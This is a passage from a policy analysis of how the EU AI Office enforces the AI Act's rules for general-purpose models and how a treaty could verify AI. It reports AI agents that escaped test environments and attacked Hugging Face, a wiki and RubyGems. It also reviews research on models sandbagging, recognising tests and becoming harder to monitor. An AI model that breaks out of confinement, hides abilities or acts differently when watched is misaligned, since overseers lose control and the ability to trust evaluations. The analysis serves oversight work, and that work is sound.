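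The dispute over unreleased models affects this duty too. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives the Commission some support for applying the duty to such models, because it expects a report when "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. But the Commission told MLex (2026), a legal news service, only that internal use such as testing "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty may not cover future ones.

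### Requests for information

If the AI Office wants more than a provider has volunteered, it can use Article 91 to demand the documentation described above and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

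EU competition law has long distinguished between two kinds of request for information, and the AI Act now does the same for the AI systems that only the AI Office supervises. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but if it answers, the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can also fine it for an incomplete reply.

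Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, and the article makes no exception for simple requests. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the underlying duties. Yet *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". A provider that ignored a request because of that title would be taking a considerable risk.

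Mätzler dates those requests from the Office to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, which fits either date. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm deals with the Office on behalf of providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

The number of recipients is also a little unclear. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, confirmed requests to more than 30 providers but gave no breakdown. Mondaq applies that figure only to the requests about transparency and copyright, while other reports apply it to the whole round. If Mondaq is right, the total may be somewhat higher.

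Those transparency requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined the Office's informal compliance talks. The companies had to supply the summary and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. The Office was following up on missing summaries, which anyone could have noticed.

The safety requests dealt with things outsiders cannot see. Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, says they covered protection against theft of the model by people or by other AI systems, outside evaluators' access, what the provider did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and monitoring of the model's use after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic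 risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The Office could check some of the answers with other people. An outside evaluator knows how long it had access to a model and what it recommended, so it could contradict a provider that exaggerated either. The Office has no similar source on a provider's defences against theft or its monitoring of users, unless an employee gives it information.

By October it was public that the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* linked the requests to the attacks that the two companies' models had made on other companies during test runs. On 2 December, Mätzler published advice to providers that still drew its lessons from the August requests. The Act obliges the Commission to keep what it obtains confidential, so outsiders cannot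 judge how good the answers were. Soares reported that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute had written that "information requests on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

### How the AI Office could find a false statement

The Office can begin by comparing a provider's documents with one another. The compute, training time and energy figures in Annex XI have to fit together. Take the run from the earlier example, in which 10,000 chips worked for 30 days to deliver about 10^25 FLOP. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.2 kilowatts, the energy used is:

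10,000 chips × 1.2 kW × 720 hours ≈ 8.6 million kWh

A provider that declared the same chips and compute but only 3 million kWh would have a discrepancy to explain. But a provider that lied carefully would make its figures consistent first, and the Office cannot use Article 91 to get the data centre's own energy figure, because the article covers only requests to providers.

The Office can also compare the Annex XI file with the Annex XII file that the provider gave its customers. Both cover architecture and the origin of the training data, so a provider that lied to the regulator about either would have to tell its customers the same lie or risk someone noticing the mismatch. If a provider revises its account of a model's dangerous abilities a week after an incident, the Office can ask for the earlier version and compare the two.

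This work takes staff, and the Commission added 38 people to the Office as enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The addition is useful, but even a large staff would be comparing documents that mostly come from the same author.

### RubyGems: an incident nobody reported

Comparing documents does not help if one of them was never written. In May 2026 some of OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public registry where programmers download software written in Ruby. Ruby Central, which runs the registry, said that it accepted no new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*).

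The public learned of OpenAI's part in this only on 11 September, from independent security researchers, who said the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about vulnerabilities. A Commission spokesman then confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv reported this on 18 September in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*.

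OpenAI may not have broken the rules. Euractiv described the report as one that EU rules require, but noted that the law is not entirely clear about how grave an incident must be. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the natural test is the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI's agents uploaded the malicious files, the incident is hard to describe as minor, because the attack closed a registry to new users for four days. If they only passed through RubyGems to reach the internet, OpenAI has a better case that it did not break the rules.

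OpenAI's position is weaker on the deadline. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and similar sources, so OpenAI can hardly claim to have been unaware after the researchers published. Five days from 11 September is 16 September, and Euractiv found no formal report on 18 September. If people at OpenAI knew earlier, the deadline was also earlier, but an outsider cannot establish that date without the company's internal records. The duty to report already applied in May, although the Commission could not impose fines until August.

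Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly and reports only its worst incidents. The company did report the Hugging Face breach, which was more serious than the wiki takeover. The takeover is harder to use as evidence either way, because Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, but Regnier had already confirmed on the record that the Commission had received a report. He refused to say when it arrived, and TNW argued that the date was what mattered. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly.

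In both cases outsiders, not the AI Office, made the incident public. The files on RubyGems were visible from the start, but the researchers needed about four months to publicly identify whose model had carried out the attack.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Ruby Central might have complained to the EU's AI Office in May if it had known whom to complain about. The Office now runs a general complaint tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on a model, and a whistleblower tool that takes confidential reports from people in the industry.

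Companies that build on a model also have a right to complain under Article 89, for instance that the supplier's documentation is wrong or missing. A complaint does not establish a violation, but a good one can give the Office grounds for an Article 91 request. Complaints will probably reveal incorrect documents more often than secret ones.

The whistleblower tool is the most promising means of finding omissions, because an employee could report an incident that left no public trace or say when the company first knew about one. Its weakness is the protection it offers. EU law protects whistleblowers, but Prović thinks the relevant directive would probably not cover employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Earlier drafts of the Code included whistleblower provisions. The final safety chapter mentions a policy of not retaliating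 only in a list, joined by "and/or", of ways a company can encourage a healthy attitude to risk. An engineer in San Francisco who reports to the AI Office would therefore rely mostly on American law, her contract and the Office's discretion for protection.

### What a nuclear inspector can measure

At a nuclear plant, IAEA inspectors can measure the material the state has declared. They weigh containers, measure their radiation, and send small samples to a laboratory.

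Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. Its books should show 305 kg at the end of the year. The measured stock comes to 304.6 kg. The difference is known as material unaccounted for:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 300 + 50 − 45 − 304.6 = 0.4 kg

The inspectors ask whether 0.4 kg is more than measurement error would explain. They also compare it with 8 kg, the amount of plutonium that the IAEA considers could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The method works because plutonium doesn't disappear, so if some is missing from the stock, either it is somewhere else or the measurements are wrong.

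Chapter V has nothing like the accounting used to check for missing plutonium, and many of its documents could not be checked that way. Incidents have no known total, so an inspector with three truthful incident reports cannot tell from them whether the company withheld a fourth. A risk assessment also has no quantity to balance. An inspector can read that a company considered and dismissed the danger of its model helping to make a weapon, but cannot measure how seriously the company considered that danger. Computing comes closest to plutonium, since a verifier with a data centre's own records could check the chip-hours it used against the declared runs.

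### What a treaty could copy

The forms could go into a treaty almost unchanged. Annex XI is a reasonable list of what a verifier would want to know about a model, and very little in it is specific to Europe. The same is true of the incident template, the four-week updates and the record-retention periods. Governments would argue about the details, but the forms would work without the Commission's powers if each state made its own developers fill them in. A treaty could also reuse the required contents of an Article 91 request, but not the duty to answer one, which depends on the EU's legal authority over companies.

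A treaty would have to replace or drop the incident category that depends on breaches of EU law on fundamental rights. More importantly, it should require developers to report whenever a model escapes its test environment, whether or not it harms anything, because a developer can establish an escape from its own logs without debating how serious the consequences were. This rule would have covered the wiki incident, and the RubyGems incident too if those agents were supposed to be confined.

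The deadlines are easy to copy, but they run from when a developer "becomes aware" of an incident. That depends on what people inside the company knew, and a company can delay it by not looking. A treaty could give developers a reason to read their logs by setting a latest start date for the deadline, for example a set number of days after the event first appears in the logs, or the day an outsider notifies the developer.

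A verifier could also copy the format of the Framework, the Model Report and the root cause analysis, but their value depends mostly on how candid the developer is. In the EU, the threat of a fine and the chance of a leak give companies some reason to be candid. Under a treaty, a government might help its developer write the report, and an employee who contacted the verifier might face prosecution at home. Member states should promise not to punish people who contact the verifier, but a state that was cheating would be the least likely to keep that promise.

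Verifiers can check some of the claims in a Model Report themselves. For example, if a developer writes that its model failed a test of hacking skill, a verifier with access to the model can run the test again.

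## Testing a model directly

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to give access to a model for testing, and on paper that access can be very wide. The tests prove less than one might hope, and the rules for protecting a model's secrets are designed for testers who don't want to steal the model.

### When the Commission may test

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may test any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate dangers at EU level, without requesting documents first. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

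Asking for documents first spares companies unnecessary tests, but it also warns them. A provider that has just answered questions about its model's hacking skills can guess what the Office will test. A treaty verifier that suspected cheating would need something closer to the systemic-risk ground, which doesn't require a document request first.

An alert from the scientific panel can lead to an evaluation on that ground. The Commission appoints the panel's 60 members for renewable 24-month terms, with at most three from any one country. Most are academics, and all serve in a personal capacity. Some come from outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Miles Brundage from the United States and Zhijing Jin from China, according to the European Commission.

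Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. The alert must include the provider's contact point, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can include information it gathered itself, and the Commission can request information from a provider on the panel's behalf.

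An alert needs the votes of a simple majority, at least 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The majority rule keeps a few alarmed members from setting off an investigation, but it also requires 31 people to agree about a model that many of them may never have tested. The Office can also investigate a systemic risk without an alert.

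On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. By late November the Commission was still sending questions. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, so that power can be judged only on its wording.

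### What the Commission can order a provider to open

Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which it asks the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The decision requesting access must contain the same formal details as a request for information, along with the Commission's reasons.

Article 2 of the implementing regulation, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, also requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work the model handles in a given time). Without such standards, a provider could formally comply by offering a connection so slow that the testers managed only a few dozen runs.

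The Commission sets a deadline for each case, as the regulation has no standard one. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes.

Article 2 lists the kinds of access in the left-hand column of this table. The right-hand column gives a typical use for each.

| Access | What a tester could do with it |
|---|---|
| Interface (API) | Send prompts and read the answers, as a paying customer's software does |
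| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the provider keeps for its staff, such as a model without its usual filters |
| Source code | Read the software that trains, runs or filters the model |
| Weights | Run the model on other computers, train it further, or compare it with another copy |
| Hosting infrastructure | See which model the servers are running and what other software surrounds it |
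| System state | Watch and change the model's internal calculations while it works |

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. This standard is useful because it lets the Commission ask for whatever the company's safety team uses, including internal tools the Commission has never heard of. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, if the Commission only wanted to know whether a chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen, the provider could reasonably object to handing over its training code.

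Providers must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially impede[s] an appropriate evaluation". Obvious examples are limits on the number of requests and safeguards that block dangerous questions. A tester who asks a model 500 questions about nerve agents looks like the kind of customer those safeguards are meant to stop.

The Commission may also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A company that could read the testers' prompts would learn which abilities they were checking, and could train the next version to refuse those questions. But a company also needs logs to notice someone copying its model, especially when outsiders have the deepest access. A sensible compromise would be to record who connected and how much data left the company's systems, but not what the testers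 typed. The regulation leaves such details to each Commission decision.

A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches of Chapter V, which is 3% of turnover or €15 million according to the Future of Life Institute and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million.

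### Who does the testing

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can recruit these experts through an open call, keep a standing list, choose members of the scientific panel directly, or use public procurement.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission. The expert signs a declaration of interests and must remain independent throughout the work.

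The Commission has to take these ties into account, but a contract within the past 12 months does not automatically disqualify anyone. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's small team, and many of them gained their skills by working for or with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the scientific panel, co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Excluding everyone with a background like his would leave the Commission with independent but inexperienced testers.

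A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may remove the expert if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria. Governments, by contrast, can refuse individual IAEA nuclear inspectors. They would probably demand the same right in an AI agreement, which would then need a rule for a state that refused everyone. The agreement's check on experts' past work would also have to cover work for governments, militaries and intelligence services, and 12 months would be too short a period for those.

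### The Commission cannot enter a developer's premises to test a model

Access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" a model probably doesn't include a right to enter a data centre. The regulation requires the provider to grant access, but gives officials no power to enter, search or seal a building. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the Act's articles on supervising general-purpose models, and none of them is about inspections. The Commission could try to make on-site testing a condition of an access decision, but if the provider refused, the Commission could fine it but could not send in the police.

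The Commission has much stronger powers in other fields. Under Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on competition investigations, its officials can arrive unannounced at a company's offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. With a court's permission they can also search private homes. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission similar powers over the largest platforms and search engines. Officials can enter "any premises, land and means of transport" of the provider, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. They can also demand explanations of its algorithms and IT systems. These powers make the law the closest EU precedent for inspecting an AI company.

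The inspection powers that the Omnibus added to the AI Act cover AI systems, not models. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the powers in the member states' negotiated version with those in competition law. Under *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, officials may enter business premises "located in the Union", examine and copy data, question staff, and seal premises and records. If a company obstructs them, the member state must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

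The result is odd for a company like OpenAI, which makes both the GPT models and ChatGPT. The AI Office could enter one of its European offices to inspect ChatGPT as a system, but not to test the underlying model. The Office may use information from such an inspection only for "the purpose of this Regulation". Because the same regulation covers the models, the Office might argue that it can reuse what it finds. A court might well see this as a way around the limits of Article 92.

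Even a full right of entry would not give the Commission access to most of the relevant computers, because the leading American developers mostly train and store their models outside Europe. An inspection in Europe can sometimes reach documents stored elsewhere. In 2024, Commission officials investigating foreign subsidies entered the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' emails stored in China. The EU courts refused to suspend the demand. But a frontier model's weights would be much harder to retrieve from an office in Warsaw than emails, because a sensible company would never make the weights accessible there.

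A treaty therefore could not take its inspection rights from Chapter V. The platform law is a better drafting model, but its powers depend on member states sending police when a company refuses entry.

### What a test can show

A test provides much stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. If a model breaks into a copy of a bank's network, it clearly has the skill to do so. A failure could mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers went about the test badly.

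A model can fail every test by chance even if it sometimes succeeds at the task. Suppose testers let a model try a hacking task 50 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate were p, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^50. That probability stays above 5% until p reaches about 5.8%, so the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence that the model succeeds once in every 17 or 18 attempts. At a 5.8% success rate, a criminal who ran the model 1,000 times could expect about 58 successes. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300 failed attempts, and for 0.1% about 3,000. The Commission's power to set minimum throughput therefore matters, because testers need enough throughput to run that many attempts.

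Better technique can also change the result. Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it tools, clearer instructions or several attempts. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev and colleagues solved 95% of a set of high-school-level hacking exercises using fairly simple prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72% on the same set. The teams used different models, so technique explains only part of the gain, but a regulator relying on the earliest figure would have badly underestimated the technology.

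A developer might train its model to hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that performed poorly unless the prompt contained a password. When the researchers trained them a little further on a few good examples of the task, without the password, the hidden ability often came back in full. A tester with only an ordinary interface would have seen an incapable model, so this is a good argument for access to weights, or at least for the right to train a copy. However, the researchers used relatively small models that they had locked themselves, and the method requires good examples, so testers must already know how to do the task.

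A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if nobody trained it to cheat. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's would probably do better.

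There is some evidence that a model can change its behaviour when it recognises a test, though recognition alone does not prove that it does. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspecting a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some of their scenarios. An outside tester could repeat that experiment only with the deepest access in the table, the ability to change a model's internal state as it works. Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and look for signs that it suspects a test, but that check may be weakening. Uuk notes that the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic included some about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

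A developer could give testers a safer version of a model than the one it sells or uses. If testers have the weights and access to the developer's servers, they can check whether the two copies match by comparing their hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one number in a file changes. But companies often compress models to run them more cheaply, which changes the hash even when nobody intends to deceive. The hash also doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, which a developer can change in an afternoon.

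An outsider can also send the same prompts to the test copy and, through an ordinary customer account, to the public product, then check whether the answers could plausibly come from the same model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this method on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's openly published Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released. The method needs only an account and no legal authority, so it would carry over easily to a treaty, but it cannot check a model that a developer uses only in-house.

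These limits affect what states should promise in an agreement. If a treaty banned models that could take over a power grid unaided, a test could prove that a state had broken the ban, but no number of failed attempts to elicit that ability would prove that a state was complying. The parties would do better to set the threshold well below the ability they fear, and to also ask testers narrower questions, such as whether a declared test result can be reproduced.

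### Keeping the model's secrets

Before appointing experts, the Commission assesses their security procedures. The experts must maintain these procedures and promise to keep sensitive information confidential. EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy under the EU's founding treaties, and the regulation extends it to the experts. Under Recital 167 of the Act, everyone who applies it should protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information.

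If the Commission opens proceedings to fine a provider, it generally may not disclose business secrets. However, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, including any confidential documents from other companies, under strict terms. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. This is a reasonable balance for a dispute between a regulator and a company, because a company should not be fined on evidence its own lawyers have never seen.

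Companies have also had practical worries. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, a journalist asked how the EU would secure it. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, promised the necessary precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, three months after selected partners did. ENISA's access to the earlier Mythos model had stalled partly because the two sides were still negotiating the terms of testing.

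All of these rules rely on punishment after the fact. An expert who leaks may lose the appointment, a career and perhaps a lawsuit. If the tester comes from a rival state, the tester's own government may have ordered the leak and may reward it. The model's weights are also an unusually good thing to steal, because a thief gets the finished product of a very expensive training run. The example model from earlier, with 100 billion parameters, would take up about 200 gigabytes if each parameter occupied two bytes. Copying it over an ordinary gigabit connection would take:

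200 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Limiting the connection speed is a defence that has little effect on testers' work, since they mostly need to take out text and scores, which are small. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, and the steady outgoing traffic would be easy to notice. This defence fails if the tester can carry a storage device out of the building.

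The testing state also has secrets to protect. A good test for biological weapons contains questions that a weapons programme would find useful, and the choice of questions shows what the testing state knows. Test results can also be sensitive. A precise measurement of how well an American model breaks into industrial control systems would interest a foreign military even if the weights never left the developer.

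Governments already restrict access on these grounds. In 2026 the United States temporarily barred Anthropic from giving its model to foreign nationals, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026). A similar rule would exclude most of the EU's scientific panel. An agreement that relied on international testers would need an exemption in each member's export laws before testing could start.

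### Ways to test without handing over the model

**On the developer's premises.** The simplest arrangement is for the testers to travel to the developer and work on its computers, leaving their phones and drives outside. The weights stay where they are. This needs no new technology, so a verification body could start with it. But the developer controls the machines, so it could substitute another model or watch the tests. Testers could reduce the risk by choosing the server themselves, checking hashes and bringing some questions that the developer has never seen, but they would still have to trust the developer's equipment.

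A verifier could test a model in its own laboratory. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment, a German trade site. ABC Color reported that the Commission wants an EU mechanism for evaluating models in 2027. Testing in such a laboratory keeps developers from watching the tests, but it also gives them the most to fear if they have to send the model's weights there. An American company that might accept a laboratory in Brussels would hardly accept one where Chinese officials worked.

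**Inside a secure enclave.** An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner. A test might go like this:

1. The developer and the testers agree on the test program, and both inspect its code.
2. The chip produces a signed statement with the hash of the program it has loaded.
3. The developer checks the hash and sends the key that unlocks its encrypted weights. The testers send their encrypted questions.
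4. The program runs and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

Neither side sees the other's secrets. Chips that can do this are already on sale, including Nvidia's AI processors, so the method could soon be practical between a company and a regulator that broadly trust each other. It is much less secure between hostile states. In 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. The attack needed physical access to the machine, which a state hosting the test would have. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and China has little reason to trust an American one.

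Jointly built equipment, an approach used in nuclear disarmament research, might solve the problem of trusting the hardware. To confirm that an object is a warhead, inspectors would have to measure radiation that reveals secrets of its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments with an "information barrier", which take the full measurement but display only a pass or a fail. The United Kingdom and Norway later designed and built such a device together. To prevent tampering, one side can build several identical copies and let the other choose which to use and which to take apart.

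The same idea could produce a computer that holds a model, runs an agreed test and displays only the score. For AI this is still a proposal, and it would be much harder to build. A radiation detector can be simple enough for both sides to understand every component, but a machine that runs a frontier model contains processors with billions of transistors, which nobody can check by taking the machine apart. A jointly built device for counting chips or limiting outgoing data would be far simpler, and rival states could probably build one first.

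## Finding a breach and penalising a company

A failed test or a missing incident report only gives the Commission grounds for suspicion. The Commission must take several formal steps before it can impose a penalty, and the company can argue its case at most of them. By early December 2026 the Commission had taken only the lightest of these steps against any provider, so the evidence on how the process works comes mostly from the written rules and the Commission's cases under other laws.

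### Asking a company to fix the problem

A case can start with a complaint, an alert from the scientific panel, or a request from a national authority. For example, an Italian regulator might be unable to finish examining a recruitment tool because it knows too little about the underlying model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the regulator could then ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's provider.

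The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, as it can before a model evaluation. The Commission can then request measures. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 93* lists these:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level
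- restricting the model's availability on the EU market, withdrawing it or recalling it

Withdrawal stops further supply of a model, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have.

The list oddly omits Article 55, which includes the duty to report incidents. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but Article 93 doesn't clearly let it order the provider to improve its reporting. The Commission could argue that the general duty to cooperate in Article 53 gives it that power.

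It is also odd that the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request better safeguards, but can request a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the EU courts would probably object if it requested a withdrawal when a better filter would have been enough, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores its requests. However, Chapter V gives it no means of removing the model, and a recall cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

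A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during the dialogue. For example, a company might promise to run its cybersecurity tests on computers without an internet connection. The Commission can make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the company certainty and the regulator a quick result, but someone still has to check that the company keeps its promise. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its promise, or if the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

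### Acting before the case is proved

A model that helps people attack hospitals could cause harm long before the European Commission finishes a case. The Commission's implementing regulation therefore lets it take interim measures before opening a proceeding. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The Commission can then keep the model off the EU market.

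The regulation gives the company no right of reply at this point, but a recital, as republished on the EU law site Springlex, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under that article, an authority normally gives a company at least ten working days to state its case before acting. In an emergency, the authority can act first but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

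The legal basis for interim measures is weaker for AI models than under EU competition law or the Digital Services Act, where the main law contains the power. For AI models, it appears only in the implementing regulation, which is meant to fill in procedural details. A provider could argue that a sales ban goes well beyond such details. It could add that Article 101, which lists the grounds for fines, doesn't mention interim measures. The Commission could avoid both arguments by requesting a restriction under Article 93, which doesn't require an open proceeding.

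The regulation also sets no expiry date for interim measures. The Commission could therefore keep a model off the market for a long time based only on a preliminary view, unless a court intervened.

### The proceeding and the company's defence

The Commission can ask questions and test models without opening a formal proceeding, which is the stage that can lead to a fine. Since October, Euronews and Punto Informatico have described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which is true in the everyday sense of the word. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the first actions are always requests for information and that opening investigations was "also possible", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also told them that all the companies had answered the August requests, according to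 Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

The open letter that Uuk described also called for market removals and fines. By early December the Commission had announced no proceeding, interim measure or fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

If the Commission opens a proceeding, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, a written account of the suspected breach, before it can impose a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, a week more than the minimum under the Digital Services Act. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or about 40,000 words. Annexes containing only evidence don't count towards the limit. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

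The provider can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. The lawyers and experts who read the unredacted file can't be employees of the provider. Until three years after the investigation ends, any of them who joins the provider or a competitor must tell the Commission. The provider has no right to see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with the scientific panel, although the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove the breach.

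The Commission then either issues a decision imposing a fine or closes the case. If a downstream company's complaint started the proceeding, that company can comment before the Commission closes the case.

### What the Commission can fine, and how much

The Commission must show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. This requirement could matter in the cases about escaped agents. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A developer that never read its logs would find it hard to deny negligence, while one that monitored its agents carefully but missed a new way of escaping would have a much better defence.

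The Commission can also fine a provider solely for refusing access to a model, ignoring a requested measure, or failing to answer a request for information or answering it wrongly. If a provider refused access and later tests showed that its model was harmless, the Commission could still fine it for the refusal. This is useful for verification because the regulator doesn't have to prove what the company was hiding. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to have their answers to requests checked for accuracy and reviewed by lawyers. The Future of Life Institute considers it "highly plausible" that the Commission can fine a company for failing to notify it of an upper-tier model or to appoint a representative, because Article 101 covers breaches of the Act's "relevant provisions".

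The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The €15 million, often called a floor, is the lowest possible maximum, and the actual fine can be much smaller. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice.

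The choice of year matters for a fast-growing company. In competition cases, the preceding year normally means the year before the decision. If a developer's turnover rose from €5 billion in 2026 to €20 billion in 2027, the maximum fine would be €150 million for a decision in 2027 and €600 million for one in 2028.

Article 101's rules for setting the amount of a penalty also mention periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. But the article does not clearly empower the Commission to impose them on model providers. A company that kept refusing access would therefore probably face a single fine, and perhaps another case later.

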